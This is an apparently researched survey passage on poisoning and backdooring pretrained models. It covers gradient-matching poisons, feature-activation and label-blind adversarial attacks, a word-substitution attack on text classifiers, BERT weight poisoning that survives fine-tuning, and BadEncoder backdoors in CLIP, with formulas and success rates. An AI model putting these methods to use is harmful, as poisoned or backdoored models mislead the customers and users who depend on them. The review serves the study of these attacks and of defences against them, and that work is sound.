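MetaPoison is too slow for a dataset as large as ImageNet. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) found a gradient-based method that needs less computation. A gradient lists how much a small change to each weight would affect the network's loss. Training reduces the loss by repeatedly moving the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

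An attacker who could add the target to the training set with the wrong label would produce a certain gradient, g_t. Clean-label poisoning rules that out, but the attacker can alter correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient, g_p, points the same way. The attacker therefore minimises

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ · ‖g_p‖).

If g_t is (3, 4) and g_p is (6, 8), they point in the same direction and B is 0. If g_p is (4, −3) instead, they are at right angles and B is 1. A small training step of size α on the poisons changes the loss for the mislabelled target by about −α · (g_t · g_p), so that loss falls whenever B is below 1, even though the target isn't in the training set.

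The attacker downloads one pretrained network and never changes its weights. The poisons start as pictures from the attacker's chosen class with small random changes. The attacker adjusts their pixels 250 times to reduce B, runs this search from eight random starts, and keeps the best set. Poisoning ImageNet this way took less than four hours of GPU time. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days.

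They also proved that the attack works if the gradients stay aligned throughout the customer's training. The attacker can only align them for one set of weights, so the proof doesn't guarantee success in practice. For example, random crops and flips, which many customers apply to training pictures, cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar crops and flips while making the poisons, the rate recovered to 91.25%.

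In a comparison on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and 1% of the images poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images was enough to succeed on eight of ten targets (80%), with one network trained for each target.

### The tests on Google Cloud AutoML

Both groups tested their attacks on Google Cloud AutoML Vision. Unlike in the 2018 vendor tests, Google's service trained the models. The researchers uploaded the poisoned datasets themselves and didn't interfere with any customer's data.

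| | MetaPoison | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, 50,000 training pictures | ImageNet, just under 950,000 training pictures |
| Share poisoned | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | 8, plus a slight colour shift | 32 |
| Network used to make the poisons | ResNet20 | ResNet-18 |
| Targets | 10 birds, to be classified as dogs | 1 otter, to be classified as a Labrador retriever |
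| Models trained | 20 | 5 |
| Success | More than 15% | 1 of 5 |
| Result on unpoisoned data | In a chart, with no figure in the text | Not reported |

A success rate just over 15% in the CIFAR-10 test would mean that the attack worked on about three or four of the 20 models. The poisons probably caused at least some of these errors, because unpoisoned networks classified most of the target birds correctly in the researchers' own tests. The attack succeeded much less often on these models than on the networks the researchers trained themselves.

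The ImageNet result is weaker. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 72%, at the 95% confidence level. Geiping and colleagues add that "Labrador retriever" was among the five most likely labels in all five models, but the lack of an unpoisoned model for comparison makes it hard to know how much the poisons contributed. Otters and Labradors are both furry and brown, and the models were only 69% accurate on ordinary test pictures. The researchers also had to allow larger changes than in their other ImageNet tests.

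The poisons made up 0.1% of the dataset. Huang and colleagues point out that this is the share of an entire class when a dataset has 1,000 equally large classes. All the poisons in this attack were Labradors, and the researchers uploaded at most 950 pictures per class, so they must have altered nearly every Labrador in the dataset. A real attacker would need to control nearly all the customer's pictures for that class.

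Neither test establishes whether AutoML used transfer learning, because both attacks can work on pretrained networks and on networks trained from random weights. According to Huang and colleagues, the service also hid its training method and network design, and let users choose only the data, the training time and how fast the finished model should run. The tests show that poisoned uploads can affect a commercial training service, but the models they attacked may not have been student models.

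### Retesting the attacks under common conditions

These success rates are hard to compare because the researchers used different networks, datasets and limits. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reran the attacks under the same conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021). Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-wrote this study and all four attack papers, so the challenge to the attacks came from the group that had developed them.

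In close copies of the original set-ups, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. Randomly cropping and flipping the training pictures cut these rates to 51% and 19%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target picture left to right after making the poisons, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. An attacker who wants a camera to misclassify a real car would have a much harder task than the original results suggest, because the car never looks exactly the same twice.

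They also objected that none of the earlier tests was true transfer learning, because the pretraining data overlapped with the data used for later training. This is not quite true of the polytope attack, since Zhu and colleagues describe using separate pictures for the two stages. But both sets came from CIFAR-10 and had the same ten classes, so the student was still relearning the teacher's task. The dog-and-fish test has a similar weakness, because InceptionV3 and its student both learned from ImageNet pictures.

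For their main comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained networks on CIFAR-100, froze the features, and trained a new final layer on 2,500 pictures from CIFAR-10, a related collection with different classes. Of these pictures, 25 were poisoned. The poisoning could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, and the classes and targets were chosen at random. A second version used TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet, with half the classes for pretraining and the other half for the student.

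| Attack | CIFAR-10, attacker has the teacher | CIFAR-10, teacher unknown | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | TinyImageNet, attacker has the teacher | TinyImageNet, teacher unknown | TinyImageNet, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
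| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

Attacks on students built on frozen features depend most on whether the attacker has the right teacher. Bullseye Polytope was very effective with that teacher but mostly failed without it. Since popular teachers are public, the higher figures are realistic for a customer who follows a well-known tutorial. A customer who uses an unusual teacher, or doesn't reveal which one, should be much safer from these attacks. The polytope attack's advantage on unknown networks also disappeared in this comparison, but its poisons were made with a single network, whereas Zhu and colleagues had used 12 or 18.

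*Witches' Brew*, which came out a few months after the first version of the retests, comes closest to a reply. Geiping and colleagues ran their attack, gradient matching, on the CIFAR-10 test for networks trained from scratch, where the older attacks had succeeded less than 3% of the time. Gradient matching succeeded about 30% of the time on average with poisons made on one network, and about 41% with poisons made on six networks of three designs. This answers the objection that poisoning works only in convenient laboratory conditions, but not the criticism of the transfer-learning tests, because neither group tried gradient matching on those.

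Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the percentage of poisoned images is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. When they held the percentage at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates varied considerably, with no consistent trend. Percentages from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

### Pretrained weights and unlearnable examples

Owners can also protect their pictures by changing them slightly, so that a model trained on them without permission performs badly on ordinary pictures. The changed pictures are called unlearnable examples. If every cat picture contains one faint pattern and every truck picture another, a network can learn the patterns and ignore the animals and vehicles. It then does well on the training pictures but little better than guessing on pictures without the patterns.

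Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that this often fails when the model starts from pretrained weights. They tested six existing methods on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights reached 10.7% to 41.3%, depending on the method. One pretrained on ImageNet, with every layer free to change, reached 23.2% to 82.7%. It reached 84.1% on unaltered pictures, so the weakest method gave almost no protection.

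This is probably because a pretrained network can already recognise useful features and needs the shortcut less. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell steadily.

Frozen pretrained features instead make feature collision easier, because the attacker can predict where the target will be in feature space. Full fine-tuning doesn't protect against every targeted attack either, since MetaPoison defeated it with only 25 poisoned images. The 2026 result applies to a different kind of poisoning, in which the data's owner alters every picture to try to ruin the whole model. A customer would soon notice that damage by testing the model on ordinary pictures.

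To restore the effect, Li and colleagues developed a method called BAIT, which gives each class its own pattern. If xⁱ is a picture from class i, yⁱ is its label and δⁱ is that class's pattern, the method solves

minimise over δ: L(f_θ(xⁱ + δʲ), yʲ), for i ≠ j,

where the weights θ minimise L(f_θ(xⁱ + δⁱ), yⁱ).

BAIT's inner problem trains a pretrained network on correctly labelled pictures with patterns that match their labels, as an unauthorised user would. The outer problem changes the patterns so that the network classifies a cat with the truck pattern as a truck. If this works, the pattern overrides what the pretrained network recognises in the picture. Like MetaPoison, BAIT simulates training before each adjustment, but only for one step. Its target classes are first wrong classes that the network easily confuses with the right one, then random wrong classes, and finally the least similar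 ones.

With BAIT, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 14.4% on CIFAR-10. When three of the older methods also used a pretrained network to make their patterns, accuracy still ranged from 56.1% to 82.7%, so this advantage alone doesn't explain BAIT's result. BAIT was less effective on tasks with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained network reached 20.8%, compared with 55.7% on unaltered pictures and 1% for guessing.

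Compressing the pictures heavily before training removed most of BAIT's effect. The CIFAR-10 model reached only 27.5% accuracy at JPEG quality 20, but 68.1% at quality 10, close to the 74.0% it achieved with equally compressed clean pictures. Li and colleagues discount this result because such strong compression visibly damages the pictures, but 68.1% may be good enough for someone who cares about the model's accuracy rather than the pictures' appearance.

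## Adversarial inputs made without knowing the student's task, 2019–2026

The feature-imitation attack of 2018 needs a picture that the student classifies as the target. An attacker trying to pass a face or voice check may have no such picture or recording, and may not know who is enrolled. From 2019, researchers developed attacks that need less knowledge of the student, some of which use only the teacher.

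### Activating one feature at a time

In *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) assumed that the attacker has the teacher but no pictures of the enrolled people, no list of classes, and no access to the student's weights or probabilities. The attacker makes a series of pictures that each drive one of the teacher's final features to a very high value and keep the others at or below zero. The attacker then submits these pictures one by one until the student accepts one.

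This works because of the linear final layer in a deep-layer feature extractor. If feature i has the value v and every other feature is zero, the student's score for class j is

Sⱼ = Wⱼᵢ · v + bⱼ.

As v grows, the bias terms matter less, and the class with the largest weight on feature i gets the highest score. The gap between scores also grows, so the softmax function gives that class a probability close to 1. For example, suppose a student has two classes with equal biases, and their weights on feature i are 0.02 and 0.01. Raising v from 50 to 1,000 increases the difference between their scores from 0.5 to 10, and the first class's probability from about 62% to about 99.995%.

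To make each picture, the attacker minimises

γ · (Fᵢ(x) − 1000)² + β · Σ_{l≠i} max(F_l(x), 0)²,

where F(x) is the teacher's final features and β is one hundredth of γ. The second term ignores negative values because the network turns them into zeros anyway. There is no perturbation budget. The search can start from a blank image, and the starting image made almost no difference to the results. The attack therefore suits an unattended device better than a desk where a guard can see the picture.

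VGG-Face has 4,096 final features, so an attacker needs to prepare at most 4,096 pictures and can use them against any student built on it. Rezaei and Liu tested students that recognised between five and 20 people, with equal numbers of training pictures per person.

| People enrolled | Student's accuracy | Pictures accepted as somebody with over 99% confidence | Average attempts to be accepted as everybody at least once |
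|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.12% | 87.82% | 48 |
| 10 | 98.43% | 83.07% | 150 |
| 15 | 97.16% | 82.05% | 323 |
| 20 | 96.87% | 79.16% | 413 |

An attacker who only needs to get in as anybody will usually succeed on the first attempt, so limiting failed attempts gives little protection. Getting in as a particular person is much harder, because the attacker can't tell which person a feature favours. Matching all 20 people took 413 attempts. It would have taken about 91 if every successful picture were equally likely to match any of them, so some people must have been hard to match. When the training set had far more pictures of some people than of others, it took 2,836 attempts.

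The student model also accepted ordinary photographs of people outside its training set 12.6% of the time at the same confidence level. A standard black-box attack succeeded 76.1% of the time but needed more than a million queries.

The method also worked on speech. With a teacher trained on spoken digits, 98.2% of the crafted inputs fooled a student that recognised five spoken commands, and 84.2% fooled one that recognised 15. Reaching every command took 37 attempts with the first student and 812 with the second.

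The extreme feature values make the attack easy to detect. In ordinary face pictures, the largest feature value averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.22. When Rezaei and Liu capped the feature values of the crafted pictures at 50, the success rate fell to 0.0007%. With a cap of 200, it was 0.27%. This fits the example above, where the student's output did not clearly favor either class at a value of 50.

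### Attacks that ignore the student's last layer

Other attackers want to change a picture slightly so that the student no longer recognises it. *Headless Horseman* (2020) showed that they can do this without the network's classification layer, which the paper calls the head.

They first tested how much the head matters when the attacker knows the classes. They trained a substitute network on CIFAR-10 and averaged its features for each class to get a centroid, μⱼ. For a picture x with features f(x), they calculated the distance to each centroid, dⱼ(x) = ‖f(x) − μⱼ‖, and used these distances in place of the head's scores. If y is the correct class, the attacker looks for the small change δ that minimises

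−log( exp(d_y(x + δ)) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ(x + δ)) ).

A large distance counts as a high score here, so the search moves the picture away from its own class and towards the others. The paper's formula maximises this quantity, but its text describes minimising it, which is the version that makes sense.

An attack that ignored the substitute network's head worked almost as well as a standard attack that used it. When each colour value could change by up to 8 out of 255, the headless attack cut a separately trained network's accuracy to 10.57%, and the standard attack cut it to 11.01%. With a limit of 4, the accuracies were 37.64% and 35.24%, respectively.

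The researchers then tried a label-blind attack, in which the attacker knows neither the student's classes nor how many there are. The attacker uses the public network with its original output layer, which the customer discarded, to rank the ImageNet classes for a picture. The attacker then picks another highly ranked class and alters the picture until the network ranks that class first. This could fail if both ImageNet classes fall within one of the student's classes, as two kinds of truck might. Still, highly ranked classes worked better than unlikely ones, probably because the features that separate similar classes are the easiest to change.

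The student in this test had frozen convolutional layers and an error rate of 22.10% on CIFAR-10. With perturbations limited to 8 out of 255, the attack raised the error rate to 66.19%, which is the fall in accuracy of "over 40%" in the paper's abstract. But random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the teacher.

The paper is also inconsistent about which network was attacked. The abstract describes a ResNet18, while the experiments section describes a ResNet50 student and then an attack on a ResNet18 feature extractor. If the attacker used a different network from the student's, the result is more impressive than if both used the same one.

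Wang and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial inputs for a teacher almost never fool its student, which seems to contradict the label-blind result. But their attack looked for the smallest change that fooled the teacher, whereas the label-blind attack can keep changing the picture up to the allowed limit. The student's sensitivity to noise probably also explains some of the difference.

### Word scores against text classifiers

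An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, attacked text classifiers by replacing words and by adding or removing sentences. They used two public teachers, GloVe and BERT. GloVe is a table that gives every word a vector, or list of numbers, with similar vectors for related words. BERT, a network from Google, produces features that depend on the whole passage.

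Their attacker needs more access than the image attacks above require. The attacker knows the student's classes and sends the student about 1,000 queries, each returning a probability for every class.

To attack a student built on GloVe, the attacker sends it single words and scores each word for each class. If a fake-news detector gives the word "Wikileaks" a probability of 0.9 of being fake and 0.1 of being real, the word scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for fake and 0 for real. To predict how the student will classify an article, the attacker adds up the word scores for each class, divides each total by the share of the vocabulary that has a positive score for that class, and picks the class with the higher result. For a fully fine-tuned student, this rule gave the correct label for 97.4% of 4,000 articles.

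Scoring the student's whole vocabulary would take 43,348 queries, so the attacker scores only common words and trains a small model to predict the other scores from the words' GloVe vectors. With 1,000 queries, this model was 89.3% accurate when the student's GloVe vectors were frozen, 62.4% when they were fine-tuned, and 52.5% when the student started from random vectors.

The attacker then rewrites the text in four steps.

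1. The attacker sorts the words by how strongly they support the current class.
2. For each word in turn, the attacker finds the 20 words with the closest GloVe vectors and keeps those that are the same part of speech.
3. The attacker substitutes the one with the highest score for the desired class.
4. The attacker stops after replacing about a fifth of the text, or when no useful replacements remain.

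The attack reversed the student's classification of 97% of film reviews and 80% of news articles, averaged over both directions. The film-review figure is for a student trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and the news figure is for a student trained without it. The average for news was 76.9% with dropout, and the average for film reviews was 95% without it.

The attack was less reliable with more classes. On internet newsgroup posts, it made the model label politics posts as the attacker's chosen topic 75% of the time on average across five other topics. The rate ranged from 100% for recreation to 3% for computers. To get these rates, the attacker considered the 300 closest words instead of 20 and often replaced about 30% of the text. With 20 classes, the average fell to 41%.

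Pal and Tople's own examples suggest that people can tell the altered texts from the originals, although Pal and Tople say they can't. Words with similar vectors aren't always synonyms. In one hostile film review, "terrible plot" became "unspeakable assassination", which a reader would surely notice.

They also conclude that transfer learning makes text classifiers easier to fool. The evidence is weak, because they compare their results with published attacks on other models. One of those attacks had reached a 97% success rate on film reviews without using a teacher, although it needed many more queries. In their own tests on fake news, the student with frozen GloVe vectors was harder to fool than the fine-tuned one. The attack succeeded on 75.3% of real articles and 54.1% of fake ones with frozen vectors, compared with 89.3% and 70.5% with fine-tuned vectors. Images usually show the opposite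 pattern. The difference is probably because the attack relies mainly on words that the student learned to associate with each class from its own training data.

Word scores didn't work on the BERT-based student, so Pal and Tople looked for other cues. In the training data, 72% of real articles reached BERT's maximum length, compared with 45% of fake ones, and the student had learned to classify short articles as fake. Removing sentences from 100 real articles cut its accuracy on them from about 90% to 12%, and the reported 78% success rate comes from this drop. The attack mostly exploits a bias in the customer's data, and it makes real articles look fake, so it doesn't help someone who wants to spread fake news.

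The other attack is meant to make the student classify fake articles as real, which is more useful to an attacker. The attacker adds sentences from a real article to a fake one until BERT's features for the two become more similar. This worked on 39 of 100 short fake articles, all of which the student had classified correctly before the attack. The added sentences also make the article longer, and this student associated length with real news, so some of these misclassifications may have nothing to do with BERT's features.

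A December 2025 paper reports that exposing a pretrained generative language model raises the risk that attackers can jailbreak (get around the safety restrictions of) models fine-tuned from it.

### One pattern for many pictures

By 2022, researchers were also attacking encoders, pretrained networks that output features for many later tasks, called downstream tasks. Developers often train encoders on unlabelled images by self-supervised learning, in which the network learns, for example, to produce similar features for two crops of the same photograph. Such an encoder has no class labels for an attacker to target.

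Yuanhao Ban and Yinpeng Dong proposed pre-trained adversarial perturbations (PAP) in 2022. Their method looks for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker can add to any picture, that strongly raises the activity of the encoder's early layers. These layers are sensible targets because a customer is more likely to freeze them than later ones.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, objected that PAP depends heavily on the encoder's pretraining data. They proposed a method called AdvEncoder, in which a second network, the generator, turns a fixed list of random numbers into a universal perturbation. They trained the generator to minimise

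α · L_adv + β · L_hfc + λ · L_q.

L_adv is low when an altered picture's features differ from those of the original. L_hfc is low when the alteration changes the picture's fine texture, which image networks rely on heavily. L_q is the size of the alteration, and the Greek letters set the balance between the terms. The texture term partly makes up for the missing labels, because a picture's features may change a lot and still be close to those of other pictures in its class.

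The attacker trains the generator on any convenient collection of images. The generator produces either a faint pattern over the whole image, which changes each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, or a visible patch that covers 3% of the image. Both attacks are untargeted.

Zhou and colleagues tested encoders trained by 14 methods, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The downstream tasks were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, German traffic signs and STL-10, another ten-class collection of everyday objects and animals. On average, the faint pattern succeeded about 76% of the time and the patch about 91%. The patch's success rate may have been close to the highest possible. If a student gave every patched picture in a balanced ten-class task the same label, that label would still be right for about one picture in ten, so the attack would score 90%. Many of the patch results for ten-class tasks are close to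 that figure.

In a harder comparison, the attacker used CIFAR-10 pictures against six ImageNet encoders, with STL-10 as the downstream task. AdvEncoder's faint pattern succeeded 53% to 62% of the time, while three versions of PAP, rerun by a competing group, ranged from 25% to 54%. SSP, an older universal attack, did better than PAP at 46% to 51%, so AdvEncoder's lead over the best alternative was fairly small. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) later compared PAP and AdvEncoder, and its results suggest that the better choice depends on what the attacker knows. PAP did best overall when the attacker had full knowledge of the pretraining stage, and AdvEncoder did best with partial knowledge.

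The attack also worked when the downstream task was to retrieve similar pictures. With one encoder, the patch cut a standard measure of retrieval accuracy on the traffic-sign collection from 93.9% to 11.6%.

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned all the layers of encoders trained with the MoCo v2+ method. They describe the attack's performance afterwards as excellent but show the success rates only in a chart.

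### Choosing the label without knowing the classes

In May 2026, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, combined an unknown task with a targeted attack. The attacker chooses a "threat image", x_t, and tries to make the student give other pictures whatever label it gives that image. For each picture x, a generator G produces a separate perturbation, and the altered picture is x′ = x + G(x). The researchers trained G to minimise

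2 · ‖E(x′) − E(x_t)‖ + ‖x′ − x‖,

where E(x) is the encoder's features. The second term keeps the altered picture close to the original.

Lei and colleagues believe that this is the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders. Its objective is nearly the same as that of the 2018 feature-imitation attack, which was also targeted and used only the teacher. The main advance is that a trained generator can alter a new picture without a separate search. The attack is targeted in a weaker sense, because the attacker knows that the altered picture should share the threat image's label but not what that label will be, since the student may have no class that fits the image. As in the 2018 attack, an attacker who wants a particular label needs a suitable picture of that class.

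The main tests used encoders trained on CIFAR-10 by ten methods. The attacker's pictures and the downstream task each came from CIFAR-10, STL-10 or Animals-10, which has pictures of ten kinds of animal. With the encoder frozen, the average success rate over the nine combinations was about 92%. The lowest rate was 21.2%, for an encoder trained by MoCo v3 when the attacker had CIFAR-10 pictures and the task was Animals-10. The rates include pictures that already had the desired label, so an attack with no effect would score about 10% on these ten-class tasks.

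The attack needed a separate perturbation for each picture. When the researchers used one fixed pattern for all pictures, the average success rate on Animals-10 fell from nearly 100% to 9.13%.

The researchers then retrained the encoder together with the student's new layers, using STL-10 as the downstream task. The table gives the success rate averaged over the three image collections the attacker drew from.

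| Method used to train the encoder | Encoder frozen | Encoder fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 100% | 99.99% |
| SimCLR | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| NNCLR | 99.93% | 99.23% |
| ReSSL | 99.64% | 84.26% |
| SwAV | 100% | 99.85% |
| VIbCReg | 100% | 100% |

The test conditions favoured the attacker, although these results look far worse for customers than those for the fully fine-tuned flower student of 2018, which targeted attacks almost never fooled. The fine-tuning test left out the four encoders with the lowest average attack success rates on STL-10 when frozen. STL-10 also shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, on which the encoders were pretrained, so the student's training was unlikely to change them much. Lei and colleagues attribute the result to how little the encoder's weights changed. Their section on fine-tuning doesn't give the learning rate or the number of epochs, so it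 is hard to judge how thorough the retraining was.

The attack also worked on CLIP, a larger public model that OpenAI trained on images and text together, with success rates from 67.7% to 100%. The paper gives the perturbation limit only as a symbol, so it is difficult to compare the attack with AdvEncoder at the same limit.

An attacker might also guess the wrong encoder. Lei and colleagues trained generators on each of four encoders and tested them on others. Excluding tests on the generator's own encoder, the average success rate was between 56% and 81%. Individual results varied widely, and a generator trained on the SwAV encoder succeeded against the VIbCReg encoder only 3.6% of the time. All these encoders had the same network design and were pretrained on CIFAR-10, so the test can't separate the effects of shared pretraining data and shared design.

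### How much shared pretraining explains

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026), Mamede, Neto and Sequeira do separate these factors. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that label a face picture as authentic or manipulated. There was one detector for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training pictures. Four of the sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth combined them all. Every detector was fully fine-tuned for 51 epochs.

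The researchers altered 2,000 manipulated pictures so that one detector, the source, would call them authentic, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. They then tested the altered pictures on each of the other 59 detectors. They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack designed to find changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Both attacks fooled the source detector more than 99% of the time on average. On the other detectors, the average success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the Carlini–Wagner version.

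Simple averages could mislead because two detectors with the same pretraining may also share a design or training data. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs that matched in the other respects. To measure the effect of pretraining, for example, they fixed the source and target's designs and training data, and compared pairs with the same kind of pretraining to pairs with different kinds. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

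| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Broad family of designs | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

Shared pretraining clearly matters, even after every layer has been trained for another 51 epochs, but how much it matters depends on the attack. With AutoAttack, its effect was less than half that of sharing an exact design. With the Carlini–Wagner version, it had the largest effect, although its lead over shared training data is well within the margin of error.

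The study's pretraining figures mostly show the effect of learning from similar data for a similar purpose. They don't directly measure the effect of inheriting the same teacher's weights, because two detectors count as sharing pretraining if both started from ImageNet or both from face recognition, even if their designs differ. The designs differed in 750 of the 870 matched comparisons behind the figures, and networks with different designs can't have the same weights. An attacker who has the student's actual teacher has a network with the same design and pretraining, and might do considerably better.

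Other differences may also have contributed, because detectors with the same kind of pretraining mostly used the same optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and scaled pixel values the same way. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Many of the detectors were also mediocre. Their average AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, was 75.3% on a mixture of manipulations, where guessing gives 50%.

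A persistent attacker could succeed more often than the low averages suggest. Mamede and colleagues counted how often at least one altered version of a picture fooled the target, using only sources that had a different design and lacked the target's full set of manipulated training pictures. By this measure, the average success rate rose to 64.48%. This is an upper limit, because the attacker may have to try 60 or 80 versions of each picture and needs some way of knowing which one worked. Even under these stricter rules, half of the eligible sources had the same kind of pretraining as the target.

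## Backdoors in general-purpose encoders and language models, 2020–2026

To plant a latent backdoor, an attacker has to anticipate one task and collect labelled images for it. Encoders trained without labels made the attacker's work easier, because customers download the same encoder for many unrelated tasks, from reading traffic signs to examining tissue samples.

Some customers don't train anything. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, so a customer can describe each class in words, such as "a photo of a truck", and assign each image to the class whose description has features most similar to the image's. This method, called zero-shot classification, involves no further training that might weaken a backdoor.

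Developers also train these encoders on far more data than they can check. OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to train CLIP, so an attacker might be able to plant a backdoor in such a model just by publishing pictures online. Language models have similar weaknesses. Researchers had backdoored BERT by 2020, and image encoders followed in 2021.

### Anticipating the customer's fine-tuning

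Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered BERT so that a rare word would control the student's answer even after the customer fine-tuned every layer. If θ stands for the released weights and FT(θ) for the weights after the customer's training, the attacker wants to solve

minimise over θ: L_P(FT(θ)),

where L_P is low when the student gives texts containing the trigger the attacker's label. The attacker can't run the customer's training, so Kurita and colleagues considered a single small step of it. As in *Witches' Brew*, the effect of the step depends on the product of two gradients, here ∇L_P for the backdoor loss and ∇L_FT for the customer's own loss. If the product is negative, the customer's training weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore adds a penalty for negative products:

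minimise L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)).

For example, suppose the two gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so a step of size 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.1, and the penalty is λ. If the second gradient is (1, 1) instead, the dot product is 3, so the same step lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.3 and there is no penalty. An attacker who lacks the customer's data can estimate ∇L_FT from a public dataset for a similar task.

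In the full method, before this search begins, the attacker also replaces each trigger word's vector with the average vector of ten words strongly associated with the desired class, such as "great" for a positive review. Fine-tuning barely changes the triggers' vectors because the triggers were strings such as "cf" and "mn", which hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT for three tasks and tried to make it classify negative film reviews as positive, toxic posts as harmless and spam as legitimate email. They measured success as the share of these texts that received the attacker's label once they contained triggers. On clean text, they measured accuracy for reviews and macro F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the classes, for the other two tasks.

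| Task | Attacker's data | Success, ordinary poisoning | Success, full method | Clean score, unpoisoned BERT | Clean score, ordinary poisoning | Clean score, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Customer's own | 100% | 100% | 92.9 | 91.5 | 92.3 |
| Film reviews | IMDb reviews | 14.5% | 100% | 92.9 | 83.1 | 92.2 |
| Toxic posts | Customer's own | 99.2% | 100% | 80.2 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
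| Toxic posts | Jigsaw comments | 74.2% | 96.7% | 80.2 | 81.2 | 80.7 |
| Spam | Customer's own | 97.1% | 57.8% | 99.0 | 41.0 | 98.8 |
| Spam | Lingspam emails | 97.3% | 60.5% | 99.0 | 41.0 | 68.8 |

The full method was usually less necessary than it appears from the IMDb result. Ordinary poisoning also succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker used reviews from Yelp or Amazon. The spam attack was much weaker, even with 30 trigger words in each email. When the attacker lacked the customer's own data, the spam attack also reduced the clean score so much that a customer would probably reject the model.

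The attack also depended on the fine-tuning settings. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the full method's success on film reviews fell to between 50.0% and 63.1%, while the accuracy of an unpoisoned model fell by only two points. The learning rate seems to matter most, since raising it alone cut success to 65.0%, while reducing the batch size alone left it at 99.7%. A customer could therefore weaken this backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but not remove it.

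### BadEncoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, planted backdoors in image encoders using unlabelled pictures and as little as one labelled example. The attacker chooses a trigger e, such as a white square, and a reference picture r of the target class. Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the altered one and s the cosine similarity between two sets of features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For one trigger and one reference picture, the attacker minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

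L₀ = −average over x of s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)),

L₁ = −s(f′(r), f(r)),

L₂ = −average over x of s(f′(x), f(x)).

Here x is any of the attacker's unlabelled pictures, and x ⊕ e is that picture with the trigger. L₀ trains the encoder to give every triggered picture features similar to the reference picture's. L₁ keeps the reference picture's features close to those from the original encoder, so that a student is likely to recognise that picture. L₂ likewise keeps the features of clean pictures close to those from the original encoder.

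All three terms were necessary. In one test, the attack's success rate fell from 99.73% to 9.48% without L₀, to 59.15% without L₁, and to 9.09% without L₂. Dropping L₂ also reduced the student's accuracy from 76% to 50%, and the student then misclassified the reference picture itself.

Jia and colleagues then altered their own copies of two published encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and one that Google had trained on ImageNet. The trigger was a white square covering about 5% of the picture. They trained small classifiers on each encoder's frozen features and also tested CLIP as a zero-shot classifier.

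| Encoder and use | Task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, altered encoder | Trigger success, clean encoder | Trigger success, altered encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 76.53% | 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| Google, trained classifier | Everyday objects | 95.66% | 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
| Google, trained classifier | House numbers | 72.55% | 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
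| CLIP, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Everyday objects | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | House numbers | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
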